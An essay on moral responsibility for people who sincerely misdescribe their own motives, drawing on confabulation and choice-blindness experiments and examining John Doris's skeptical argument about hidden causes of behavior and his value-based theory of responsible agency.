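# Moral responsibility for agents who misdescribe their own motives

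## Misdescribed motives and the senses of responsibility

Moral responsibility is the standing that makes praise or blame a fitting response to what a person does. How much blame someone deserves seems to depend partly on why they acted. But when people are asked why they acted, they can sincerely cite reasons that did not move them and miss the ones that did. Philosophers disagree about how such mistakes affect responsibility.

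In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, Doris (2018) imagines someone who makes a hurtful remark out of cruelty while thinking they are speaking out of honesty. Doris thinks the listener may well hold the speaker responsible, and might defend this by saying, "Whatever he thought he was doing, he really wanted to be cruel."

Suppose a friend has written a dull first novel and asks over dinner what everyone thought of it. The speaker answers that it was dull from the first page. Asked about the remark the next day, the speaker sincerely explains that a friend deserves the truth, but they actually made it because they wanted to see the friend wince.

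The friend might hold the remark against the speaker, or the wish behind it, or the explanation that came afterward. These are separate complaints. Someone without any cruelty could have made the same remark out of tactlessness. The speaker could have felt the same cruelty and admitted it. And if nobody had asked for an explanation, the speaker would not have given a false one, but the friend would still have had a complaint. So whatever is wrong with misdescribing one's motive, it is not what made the remark cruel.

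### Motives and justifying reasons

The speaker's explanation is plausible because honesty counts in favor of the remark. The friend asked, and the answer was true. A consideration that counts in favor of an act is a justifying reason for it, whether or not it motivated anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The justifying reason exists in both cases, but only an honest minister acts on it.

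A person can accept a reason as a good one and do exactly what it recommends, yet not act for that reason. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who notices that vacuuming early in the morning makes sense because there will be no time later, and also that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor. They might act on only one of these reasons. In 1963, Donald Davidson made this possibility central to his argument that the reasons people act on cause their actions. If he is right, knowing which reasons a person had in mind does not settle which of them caused the action, and the person can pick the wrong one.

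The entry reserves the phrase "motivating reason" for a consideration in light of which someone acts, which excludes emotions such as jealousy. That is too narrow for the dinner party, where the friend's complaint is about cruelty. Blame requires a wider sense of motive, meaning the consideration or desire that moved the agent, whether or not the agent knows it. Most accounts of acting for a reason require the agent to believe the consideration they act on. The cruel speaker easily meets this requirement because they believe the remark will sting, but they don't also believe that this is why they are making it.

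### Lying, self-deception, confabulation and rationalization

People misdescribe their motives whenever they give a false account of why they acted. These cases differ in whether the speaker believes the account and, if so, what keeps them from seeing the truth.

Unlike a liar, who can see the truth, a self-deceived speaker believes her false account of her motives, at least consciously, because some desire has pushed the truth aside. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes Susan, whose libertarian friends tell her that she has no duty to pay taxes. She does not find their arguments very convincing, but she badly wants to fit in, so she comes to judge that she should not pay. Underneath, she still believes that she should. If Susan then attributed her decision to the force of the arguments, she would be sincere, but her wish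 to belong would have kept her from seeing her real motive.

Confabulation is also sincere, but it stems from ignorance. *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality* (Jefferson 2018) uses the word for confidently reporting something that has no adequate grounding in the facts and is normally false. The correct explanation is not available to the person, who fills the gap instead of admitting that they do not know. A confabulator can be right by luck, but the report is still a confabulation because it lacks adequate grounding.

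A rationalization presents one's conduct as reasonable or justified. In Jefferson's example, a person walks past a beggar sitting in icy rain, then watches a friend stop and give him money. Uncomfortable with the contrast, the person reflects that the beggar would only have spent the money on drugs. The person may well be able to recognize the true explanation, which is that it was cold and the wallet was hard to get at, but does not endorse it. Jefferson points out that the person could also use the thought about drugs purely as a defense, by admitting that the cold was the reason and adding that keeping the money happened to be right. Someone who did that would be rationalizing without misdescribing their motive. Few people do this, because it makes the rightness of their conduct look accidental.

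More often the person offers the justification as the explanation. When they do so sincerely, to fill a real gap in their understanding of what they did, the rationalization is also a confabulation. Doris instead reserves "confabulation" for clinical patients and calls everyday cases "rationalizations", without implying bad faith. Jefferson's usage is more helpful for questions of blame, because it lets us ask whether the person could have seen the truth. Doris's cruel speaker could belong in more than one of these categories. Perhaps the speaker could have noticed the cruelty but preferred not to look, or perhaps they couldn't have noticed it and "honesty" was their most plausible guess.

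Confabulations can also be unflattering. Jefferson imagines refusing a friend a business loan out of ordinary worry about losing the money, then concluding, in a self-accusing mood, that the motive was envy.

### What the false account hides

What a misdescription conceals probably matters more for blame than how it came about. The speaker of the dinner-party remark had a bad motive and makes it sound better than it was, so a friend who learns the truth has grounds to think worse of them.

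In another of Doris's examples, an undecided voter enters the booth and settles on a candidate who promises to restore the country's greatness. In fact, the candidate's place at the top of the ballot tipped the decision. The ballot order is a hidden non-reason, meaning a cause of behavior that the agent would not offer as a justification. Learning about it raises doubt about whether the voter's own preferences and judgment had much to do with the vote, but it does not make the voter look wicked.

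People can also fail to recognize their good motives. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to "steal" him from his owner. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly reads Huck as responding to Jim's humanity without being able to become aware of that response. If someone asked Huck why he helped, he would presumably give a worse account of himself than he deserves. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise anyway, though other philosophers disagree.

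Bad motives are harder to distinguish from non-reasons than these examples suggest. The cruel speaker would not offer cruelty as a justification either, so cruelty might seem to count as a non-reason under the definition just given. But cruelty is a desire with an aim, which the remark achieved. Doris observes that factors like ballot position are scarcely intelligible as objects of desire. A person can want to hurt a friend, but it is hard to see what it would be to want, for its own sake, to vote for whoever is listed first.

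### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Calling the speaker responsible for the remark could mean several things. Attributability means that the remark reflects on the speaker, as an expression of something in their character or outlook. On Gary Watson's account, an attributable act represents what the agent stands for. Answerability means that the friend can properly ask the speaker to justify the remark. Accountability means that the friend may hold the speaker to a demand, such as the demand not to humiliate people for pleasure, and may respond with blame or sanctions if the speaker has breached it.

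David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a complete theory of responsibility needs all three of these senses. Smith's reply, also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), defended a single, unified notion. Shoemaker later developed his scheme in a book. According to *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability their judgment, and accountability their regard for others. An agent may be responsible in one of these senses but not another.

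Misdescribed motives affect each sense of responsibility differently. If the cruelty is really the speaker's, the remark reflects on them whether they see it or not. Answerability is less straightforward, because when the friend asks for a justification, the speaker defends honesty, which is not what moved them, and leaves the cruelty undefended. Others can also ask the voter to justify the vote, and may get a good justification, even if the vote reveals nothing about what the voter stands for.

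Accountability involves blame, and philosophers disagree about what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes it as a response to a moral agent on the basis of something wrong, bad or otherwise objectionable in their actions, attitudes or character. This excludes the merely causal sense in which a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbor. On some theories the response is a judgment, for instance that the person showed ill will. The standard objection is that one can make the judgment without blaming. A criminal may see that a partner's crime is wrong and admire how skillfully the partner carried it out. Other theories therefore identify blame with an emotion such as resentment, a change in one's attitudes and intentions toward the person, or a form of protest. The friend at dinner could do any of these things, and would probably do several.

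The emotional theories descend from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which introduced the term "reactive attitudes" for responses such as resentment, indignation, guilt and gratitude, by which people hold one another responsible. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, describes them as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show toward each other and themselves. Pamela Hieronymi quotes Strawson's example in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*. If someone steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt or malice, but I will generally resent it only in the second case.

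On Strawson's view, resentment responds to the attitude behind an act. But it depends on what the injured person believes about that attitude, so a false account of the speaker's motives can distort it. A friend who accepts the speaker's explanation may stop resenting a remark that deserved resentment. Guilt can be distorted in the same way, since a speaker who thinks they were being honest sees no cruelty to feel guilty about.

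### What the agent must control and know

Philosophers usually place two conditions on responsibility for an act. The control condition requires that the agent acted with enough freedom or control, and the epistemic condition concerns what the agent knew or believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the epistemic condition with John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault.

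The encyclopedia lists four things that John might need to be aware of: what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* has much the same list and adds knowing how to perform the act. Neither list includes the agent's own motive. Carolina Sartorio's proposal comes closest to including it. She argues that people can be blameworthy if they are aware of acting from morally reproachable reasons, even if they do not realize that the act is wrong overall. Awareness of a bad motive is then one way to meet the epistemic condition, but it does not follow that someone who lacks that awareness is excused.

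The voter's case bears mainly on control, because if ballot position decided the vote, the voter's judgment may not have determined it. The dinner-party speaker seems at first to meet both conditions. They chose their words freely, knew the words would hurt, and could have said something kinder or nothing.

Awareness of moral significance is the difficult requirement. Some philosophers think the agent must believe that the act is wrong. Others think it is enough to be aware of the features that make it wrong, whether or not the agent sees them as wrong-making. If the remark would have been wrong whoever made it, because nobody should humiliate a friend at their own dinner table, then the speaker can know everything relevant about its wrongness while being mistaken about why they said it. But if a blunt answer to a direct question is permissible when it comes from honesty, and cruelty is what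 made this one wrong, then a speaker who cannot see their cruelty is unaware of the feature that made the remark wrong. Their ignorance of their motive is then also ignorance of the remark's moral significance. Whether the speaker has an excuse may therefore depend on how far an act's motive helps to make it wrong, which the usual lists of what an agent must know leave open.

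## Experiments on people's explanations of their own choices

The dinner-party speaker and the voter are invented, and a theory of responsibility could treat such people as rare exceptions if healthy adults rarely mistook their own motives. Psychologists have looked for real cases. To catch someone giving a false explanation, they need to know something about the choice that the person does not. They can vary a feature of the situation, such as the order of the options, and see whether choices change with it. Or they can deceive people about what they chose and then ask for their reasons.

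### Causes that go unmentioned

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. An interviewer asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. People favored the pair on the far right, choosing it almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have influenced them, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

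Nisbett and Wilson discovered the position effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments. They were not sure why position mattered. Shoppers may have been in the habit of waiting to choose until they had seen everything, which would favor the last item they saw.

The shoppers left out a cause of their choice and denied it when asked, but the reasons they did give may not have been false. Suppose a shopper said that the last pair felt smoother. It was no smoother, but it may have seemed so because she came to it last, and that impression may have led her to choose it. Her account of her motive would then be accurate but incomplete, because she wouldn't know what caused the impression. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly defends introspection, arguing that researchers have wrongly expected it to reveal the causes of a decision,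 when its proper target is the deciding itself. This defense doesn't cover the shoppers' denials that position had any effect, since those were claims about causes, and as a group the shoppers who made them were wrong.

"As a group" matters here because some of the people who chose the right-hand pair would have chosen it anywhere in the row, and nobody can tell which ones. Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows the problem more clearly. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, hoping to hear "Tide". Across eight cues, memorizing the pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. But if the cues doubled the rate,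 about half of the students who gave an expected word would have given it anyway, and some of them may have explained themselves correctly.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain their own responses are usually judging what would plausibly cause such a response, much as an onlooker might. As evidence, they describe giving students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it increased the emotional impact, and students who saw it only afterward predicted almost exactly the same effect. Reading the description in context seems to have given students no special insight into how it affected them.

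If this account is right, people will often explain themselves correctly, because the cause of a response is often the obvious one. They will be wrong when the cause is something they would not think of, such as the position of a pair of stockings, or when an obvious candidate had no effect.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

One experiment used a card trick to avoid the difficulty of telling which individuals are mistaken. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the participant the rejected one, and asked why they had chosen it.

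Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 switches, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes switches they identified in interviews afterward. They did somewhat better when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but no better when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness". Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a trick.

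Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a blond woman might say they liked her dark hair. Those features cannot be what drew them to the original face, so this study, unlike the stocking study, shows that particular people gave false reasons. Not every unnoticed switch shows this, though. Many participants gave reasons that could apply to either woman, such as that she had a nice face. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, for instance praising the woman's smile when the photograph now in front of them showed a solemn face.

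Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found them just as emotional, detailed and confident as the others. A listener therefore can't identify a true explanation by how confidently it is given. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting needs proof. The ratings do not establish that, because true and false explanations could sound alike even if most ordinary explanations were true.

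The trick also gave participants a false belief about what they had chosen before they said anything about why. People explaining themselves don't usually have such a belief. The dinner-party speaker, for example, knows which remark they made. The photograph experiment is still relevant to ordinary cases because it shows how readily people supply reasons that played no part in their choice, apparently without feeling that anything is missing. It does not uncover a hidden motive behind the original choice.

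### Moral views defended in reverse

Preferences between strangers' faces may be too trivial to remember well. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick on moral opinions. They recruited 160 people walking through a park and had them rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some participants rated statements of general principle, and others rated statements about issues then prominent in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

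Some of the statements were on a strip of paper attached to the first page. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the strip stuck to the clipboard's back, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly agreed that the government should forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should permit it. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter also restated each view as a question.

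Participants corrected 47.2% of the reversals, either immediately or when the experimenter questioned them afterward. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to all three raters, who did not know the original views.

These participants gave false explanations of their original ratings, since an argument for surveillance cannot be why someone opposed it. But the more important result is that their attitudes were less settled than the ratings suggested. Indifference alone doesn't explain this, because the undetected reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the scale, and participants missed about a third of reversals even when their original answer was a 1 or a 9. People with more extreme ratings did catch more reversals, so the strength of an opinion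 matters somewhat. But how strong participants said their moral opinions were in general did not predict who would notice.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that people who accept a reversal had no real opinion, partly because that would mean about half the population has no real opinion on the most visible moral issues of the day. They suggest that some participants may have been flexible, which can be sensible when an issue is complicated. Either way, it is hard to know which view to attribute to someone who opposes surveillance on paper and defends it aloud a few minutes later.

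### Did the participants really fail to notice?

Researchers have repeatedly found that people fail to report when their choices have been switched. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) used a computerized version of the task, in which 80 participants accepted 77% of switched faces. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), from a different laboratory, found that participants reported only about 20% of switches in one experiment and 14% in another. Neither study repeated the stocking experiment. Participants in both studies picked their reasons from a list, so the results are better evidence that people fail to report switches than that they freely invent reasons.

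Participants who don't report a switch may still have noticed it. This matters for responsibility because someone who knowingly plays along is not confabulating. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested 64 people on a computer. After the experiment, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the switched pairs. With color photographs, participants correctly identified about 83% of the switches they had not reported at the time. Ten people had reported no switches, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted making up reasons for the picture in front of them.

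Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of all the switches they did not report. But with black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original photographs, participants later identified only 29% of the unreported switches. Their pupils widened at the unreported switches too, which suggests that they registered something, but they may not have known that they were looking at the wrong face. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. Someone who has just watched an experimenter hand over a card has less reason to suspect a fault than someone looking at a computer screen.

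Marchant and colleagues found further evidence that participants' silence about switches depends on trust. Partway through one experiment, they staged a computer error and had an actor, posing as a researcher, fix it either competently or ineptly. Participants who had dealt with the inept researcher reported 44% of the next switches, compared with 11% for those who had dealt with the competent one. Perhaps the first group had noticed earlier switches too and now felt free to say so. Or perhaps they had vaguely sensed that something was wrong but doubted themselves, and could now doubt the researcher instead.

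But reluctance to complain cannot be the whole explanation. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* reports an online experiment in which people accepted outcomes they had not chosen, even after the researchers told them to look out for false ones. Choice blindness is probably real but less common than the early detection rates suggest. Some explanations taken for sincere confabulation may have come from people who were being polite.

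### Blame and the missing rate

Most of these experiments bear on blame only indirectly, because nobody wrongs anyone by preferring one pair of stockings or one photograph to another. Position in a row, like ballot order in the voter's case, is not a reason to choose something, and the stocking study makes it plausible that such causes can affect choices without people's knowledge. Participants in the photograph study gave false explanations even though they had little to be ashamed of, which counts against the assumption that people misdescribe their motives only to protect their self-image.

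Research on bystanders comes closer to conduct that people blame each other for. Nisbett and Wilson discuss experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses are present. In one experiment, participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. No matter how Latané and Darley put the question, participants denied that the other people had influenced them. A person who failed to help and cites some other reason may therefore be wrong about why they didn't help. But the evidence again concerns groups, and some individuals may have failed to help for the reason they gave. Nisbett and Wilson add that people may be strongly motivated to deny that something as trivial as the presence of others kept them from helping.

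The moral survey bears on blame differently, because people resent each other's opinions about immigration or war. Someone about to condemn an acquaintance for such an opinion has some reason to wonder how firmly the acquaintance holds it. But no participant in any of the experiments had a cruel motive and sincerely described it as honesty, as in the dinner party example. It is reasonable to guess that this happens, based on ordinary life and on how easily people produce false explanations in other settings, but these researchers did not test it.

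These studies also don't show how often people misdescribe their motives. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose their situations largely because they expected participants to be wrong. Most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did matter, so the experiments were less skewed toward error than they had intended. But a handful of situations devised by psychologists is still not a sample of daily life. The choice blindness figures are even less suitable, since they measure how often people miss a deliberate deception. As Johansson and colleagues point out, people in everyday life very seldom reach for one thing and end up holding another.

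To estimate how often people wrongly explain their own choices, researchers would need a representative sample of everyday explanations and independent knowledge of what caused each act. They rarely have that knowledge outside the laboratory. The rate could also vary greatly with what is being explained, such as taking an umbrella or snubbing a colleague. A theory of responsibility has to account for healthy adults who give fluent, sincere but wrong explanations of their own acts, without assuming that such people are either rare or typical.

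## Doris's skeptical argument and his answer from values

In his 2015 book *Talking to Our Selves*, John Doris argues that hidden causes of behavior put ordinary blame in doubt as long as they are a realistic possibility in each case. His skeptical argument therefore does not require anyone to know how often people misdescribe their motives. Doris does not conclude that people should stop blaming each other, because he thinks the doubt comes from a common assumption about how well responsible people must know themselves, and that a theory without this assumption can avoid it.

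Doris uses the term reflectivism for the assumption that people exercise agency by consciously reflecting on what to think and do, and then acting accordingly. The reflection must also be accurate, so the reasons a responsible person cites for an act must be among its causes. Doris finds this view in much of Western philosophy, especially among followers of Kant such as Christine Korsgaard, though he expects some of them to deny holding it. In *"Defeaters" Don't Matter*, a commentary printed with Doris's summary of his book, Ward and Machery (2018) suspect that some of these philosophers believe only that agency depends on a general capacity to reflect. That would not commit them to requiring reflection before every responsible act.

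### From hidden causes to doubt about blame

The argument concerns morally responsible agency, which is what makes it reasonable to be angry at a person who jabs you with a fork but not at a bee that stings you. It runs as follows:

1. If an act has a defeater among its causes, the person did not exercise responsible agency in doing it.
2. For any particular act, nobody can confidently rule out a defeater.
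3. Holding people responsible without ruling out defeaters risks wronging them, and so is unjustified.
4. Therefore, nobody is ever justified in holding anyone responsible.

A defeater is a cause of an act that is not a reason for it, such as the ballot position that tipped the voter's choice. Doris distinguishes this from weakness of will, because the voter did not give in to a desire against their better judgment. Doris does give in to such a desire when he eats a donut that he knows he will regret. But he wants the donut because it is delicious, and he accepts pleasure as a reason for eating, so he is still responsible for eating it.

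Every act has some causes that nobody would cite as reasons, such as the first meeting of the agent's parents. Doris keeps these from counting as defeaters by considering only what belongs in the most illuminating psychological explanation of the act. He admits that he has no tidy rule for deciding what belongs, and that the decision may come down to a "sniff test".

Doris thinks we cannot rule out a defeater by asking the person, because her experience of deciding is untrustworthy. He describes a patient who did not realize she was paralyzed on one side. She said that medical students had been prodding her all day and that she did not want to use her left arm, presenting an inability as a decision. Doris acknowledges that healthy people differ from this patient in some ways. But the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced their choice were healthy, and their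 denials did not help rule out that influence.

Doris argues that defeaters are a live possibility, because psychologists keep finding influences of this kind in many areas of research. By contrast, philosophers have long raised doubts about knowledge by imagining an evil demon who deceives everyone, and most people feel free to ignore the demon because there is no evidence that it exists. Doris wrote during a controversy over famous psychology experiments that other researchers could not replicate, and he does not rest his argument on any single finding. If ballot order turned out to have no effect, he would use another example.

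Doris accepts that blame does not require certainty, and says that the confidence he has in mind is moral. Blame and punishment are burdens, and it is unjust to impose them on someone who does not deserve them. Suppose a woman shuns a colleague over something he did, then learns that a defeater caused it. If her evidence was good enough at the time, she made a mistake but did him no wrong; otherwise, she treated him unjustly. Doris holds that people who blame should have enough evidence that they will have done no wrong even if new facts prove them mistaken. The amount required presumably depends on how much the blame will harm the other person.

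This is why Doris's argument does not depend on an estimate of how common defeaters are. He allows that they might be rare enough to ignore, but because nobody knows the rate, he puts the burden of proof on the person who blames.

That choice can be questioned, because neither skeptics nor defenders of blame can show how common defeaters are, and withholding blame also does moral harm. If a man humiliates his sister and their family doesn't hold him responsible because some non-reason might have moved him, they may wrong her. Doris's standard protects people from unjust blame without considering people whose justified complaints go unanswered.

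### Two votes in fifty-one

Ballot order can be used to quantify the risk. Miller and Krosnick (1998) analyzed Ohio's 1992 election returns and found reliable effects of name order in 48% of 118 races. The effects nearly always favored the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percent. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* reports some scholars' caution that most studies focus on the effect of being first. The difference between first and second place may be relatively small.

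Randomizing the order of candidates on a ballot helps separate the effect of order from everything else. California has done this for statewide offices since 1975, and Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used its elections to estimate that effect. In a hypothetical example, a large town prints two versions of its ballot and distributes them at random. One of the two candidates promises to close the homeless shelter. She gets 51% of the vote when listed first and 49% when listed second.

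Of 100 typical voters who saw her name first, 51 voted for her. Some of the 51 would have voted for her in either position, and the rest did so only because she was first. If the same 100 people had seen her name second, 49 would have voted for her. The 49 would include everyone who supports her in either position, plus anyone who votes for her only when she is second. The steady supporters count in both totals, so people who vote for her only when she is first must outnumber by two those who vote for her only when she is second.

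At least two of her 51 votes therefore depended on the order, and there may have been more. If five people would have voted for her only if she were second, then seven of the 51 votes depended on her being first. The totals don't show how many votes depended on the order or who cast them.

At least two of the 51 people who voted for this candidate would have chosen her rival if the names on the ballot had been reversed, so someone who blames one of the 51 at random for that choice has at least about a 4% chance of blaming such a voter. That risk seems acceptable if the blame amounts to being a little cold toward a neighbor. It is harder to accept for someone who organizes a boycott of businesses owned by all 51, since the boycott would target every voter who would have switched.

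It also matters what the voters are being blamed for. A voter whom the order of the names could sway probably had no strong preference between the candidates. Hugo Mercier, another commentator, points out that whatever left her without one is then more relevant to her vote than the order. If she knew about the plan for the shelter and did not much care, a neighbor who resents her for wanting it closed is mistaken, but one who resents her indifference may be right. The order explains why she chose one candidate over the other, but not why the fate of the shelter did not decide her vote. Doris's first premise is too broad for this case, because it treats a defeater as canceling responsibility for the whole act.

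Doris would respond to the low odds by pointing out that ballot order is only one influence among many. Small effects can matter in practice. For example, doctors recommend aspirin to prevent heart attacks even though the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack is only 0.02. Small effects can also add up. If ten independent influences each had a 2-in-51 chance of tipping a given vote, the chance that at least one would tip it would be about one in three.

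Fowers and colleagues objected that the influences are just as likely to cancel each other out as to accumulate. Doris replied that attributing agency would then be like flipping a coin. But this follows only if the influences must either accumulate or cancel out, and in many cases they may be too weak to change the outcome.

People who blame others also have some idea of where defeaters are likely. Miller and Krosnick found stronger order effects when the ballot did not list party affiliations and when a race had received little publicity. A vote for an obscure county office is therefore more suspect than a vote in a famous contest with party labels, though this does not show that any individual voter was unaffected.

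### The comparison with visual illusions

Hirstein and Sifferd (2018), in *Grounding Responsibility in Something (More) Solid*, think that researchers who study mistakes are liable to overestimate how common those mistakes are. They compare confabulation to visual illusions. Cognitive scientists have cataloged perhaps hundreds of illusions, yet people see accurately most of the time. Everyone has mistaken a stranger for a friend, but people recognize each other without effort far more often.

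Hirstein and Sifferd add that a serious mistake about oneself usually requires both a false first impression and a failure to correct it. Someone might think he need not repay a loan because the friend who made it seems wealthy, when really he would just prefer to keep the money. He may then notice that he is being selfish. Hirstein and Sifferd think that such false first impressions are fairly common, that failures to correct them are less common, and that being unable to correct them is rarer still. If he could have corrected his mistake, they think, he is responsible for it. They also suggest that people check themselves mainly when the stakes seem high, so studies of small matters, such as whether office workers pay for their coffee, do not show human self-knowledge at its best.

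Doris responds to the claim about capacities rather than guess at frequency. Someone acting under coercion has an excuse even though he still has the capacity to act otherwise, because circumstances keep him from using it. Having the capacity to correct a mistake is therefore not enough for responsibility. Doris finds it more promising to ask whether the person had a fair opportunity to resist the influence, and he doubts that people have one when they know nothing about the influence. This reply suits ballot order better than the loan, because the borrower has an obvious reason to distrust a thought that saves him money, whereas most voters have never had reason to wonder about the order of the names.

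Doris discusses vision in his reply to two other commentators, Collerton and Perry, who had compared it to reflection. He grants that vision and reflection are both useful despite their flaws, but says that usefulness does not prove the skeptic wrong, because wasps get by very well without being morally responsible agents and perhaps people could too.

This does not fully answer Hirstein and Sifferd, who say that vision is mostly accurate as well as useful. A better reply is that people can independently check what they see. Someone who greets a stranger as a friend finds out within seconds. But a man who believes he criticized a colleague's work out of concern for standards, when he was really envious, may never discover his mistake. People trust their eyesight because it has a long record of successful checks, and most explanations of motive have no such record. The comparison with illusions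 shows that a set of errors does not prove general unreliability, but it gives no reason to think that people are usually right about their motives.

In their commentary, Lambert and Dennett point to the success of everyday prediction. Drivers anticipate what other drivers will do without knowing which billboards they have just passed, which should be impossible if trivial influences constantly swayed people's behavior. Doris responds by distinguishing rigid situations from fluid ones. Signs, lanes and social expectations constrain drivers, so trivial influences have little effect on them. He expects these influences to cause more trouble in romance, politics and choosing a career, where behavior is less constrained. If he is right, the skeptical worry is strongest in the less regimented parts of life, which include many of the matters that people blame each other for.

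### Values that people need not know they have

On Doris's theory, people exercise responsible agency when their behavior expresses their values. A smoker directs himself when he resists a craving because he values his health, but not when he guiltily gives in to it. Doris treats values as fairly strong and lasting desires for things the person wants for their own sake. She must accept these desires as settling what she plans to do and be willing to cite them in defending her plans. But she need not know that she has them or that she would be willing to cite them.

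An act can also match a value without expressing it. Suppose someone who is trying to quit smoking is so horrified by the offer of a cigarette that he faints. His concern for his health kept him from smoking, but only by a fluke. To express the value, his behavior would have to be guided by a goal connected with it, as it would be if he refused the cigarette.

Because the theory does not require people to describe their motives correctly, a false explanation does not by itself rule out responsibility, nor does a true one establish it. Responsibility depends on whether the act came from something the person values. Doris thinks this is easier to discover over time than on a single occasion, just as a doctor may keep a patient overnight because one reading is hard to interpret. A friend, for example, might notice that someone is often miserable after a day at a supposed dream job. If a person's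 thoughts, explanations and actions consistently fit the same value, it is implausible that a long run of unrelated defeaters produced them all.

In the imaginary town, a single vote reveals little. But if a resident has also written letters against the shelter for years, and has voted for its opponents whether they were listed first or second on the ballot, ballot order can't reasonably explain all of that behavior.

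Even so, each act in a pattern could have a defeater. Ward and Machery imagine Reyna, who brings reusable bags to the grocery store. Her behavior expresses the value she places on the environment, but it is also influenced by her extroverted personality, which she would not consider a reason to use the bags. Ward and Machery propose that expressing at least one value should be enough for responsibility, whatever other influences are present. Doris thinks this standard is too permissive. If someone secretly gave him a drug that briefly magnified the small value he places on tasty food, and he devoured a tray of donuts, he would be expressing a value but would have an excellent excuse. He prefers to ask case by case which influences best explain the act. That is sensible, but it means that patterns support confidence about what someone values, and only indirectly about why they acted on a particular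 day.

Hirstein and Sifferd object that the most important judgments of responsibility are about what someone did on a particular occasion. A criminal court must decide what a defendant intended at the time of the crime, and American rules of evidence forbid using past crimes to show that someone acted in character. Doris, replying to a different critic about the law, says that his subject is everyday relationships and that the same theory of responsibility need not suit every setting. Friends and relatives usually have a history to draw on. But people also blame strangers for single acts, and in those cases the theory often gives them no way to meet the skeptic's standard of confidence, which Doris accepts.

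Bad motives raise a further difficulty, because a desire that someone would never defend is not a value by Doris's definition. If the dinner-party speaker would be appalled to discover their own cruelty and would refuse to defend the remark by appealing to it, then the cruelty is not one of their values, and it begins to look like a defeater. A speaker who would shrug and say that the friend deserved to suffer, however, would be responsible. It would be strange if being decent enough to feel ashamed of cruelty removed someone's responsibility for it.

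Another commentator, Maibom, worries more generally that the theory makes people responsible for very little wrongdoing. Doris replies that wrongdoers often act on ordinary values that they have weighed badly. A person who cheats on a partner may value sexual pleasure, which is not wicked in itself, and value the promise of fidelity too little. The dinner-party speaker might have valued being amusing and given too little weight to the friend's feelings. That would make the speaker responsible, but more for thoughtlessness than for the cruelty the friend complained of.

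### How false accounts can help

Doris doesn't require people to know themselves, and he even thinks that false beliefs about oneself often help people live by their values. A mediocre professor who believes he is talented may put in the long hours that eventually produce good work. Married people in one study put their own chance of divorce at 10% on average, and their most common answer was zero, although estimates of the divorce rate in the population often run from 40% to 60%. Doris speculates that couples who exaggerate their control over a troubled marriage are more willing to make the effort that might save it. The figures don't establish this, since people in good marriages have reason to be optimistic, and their optimism may result from the marriage going well.

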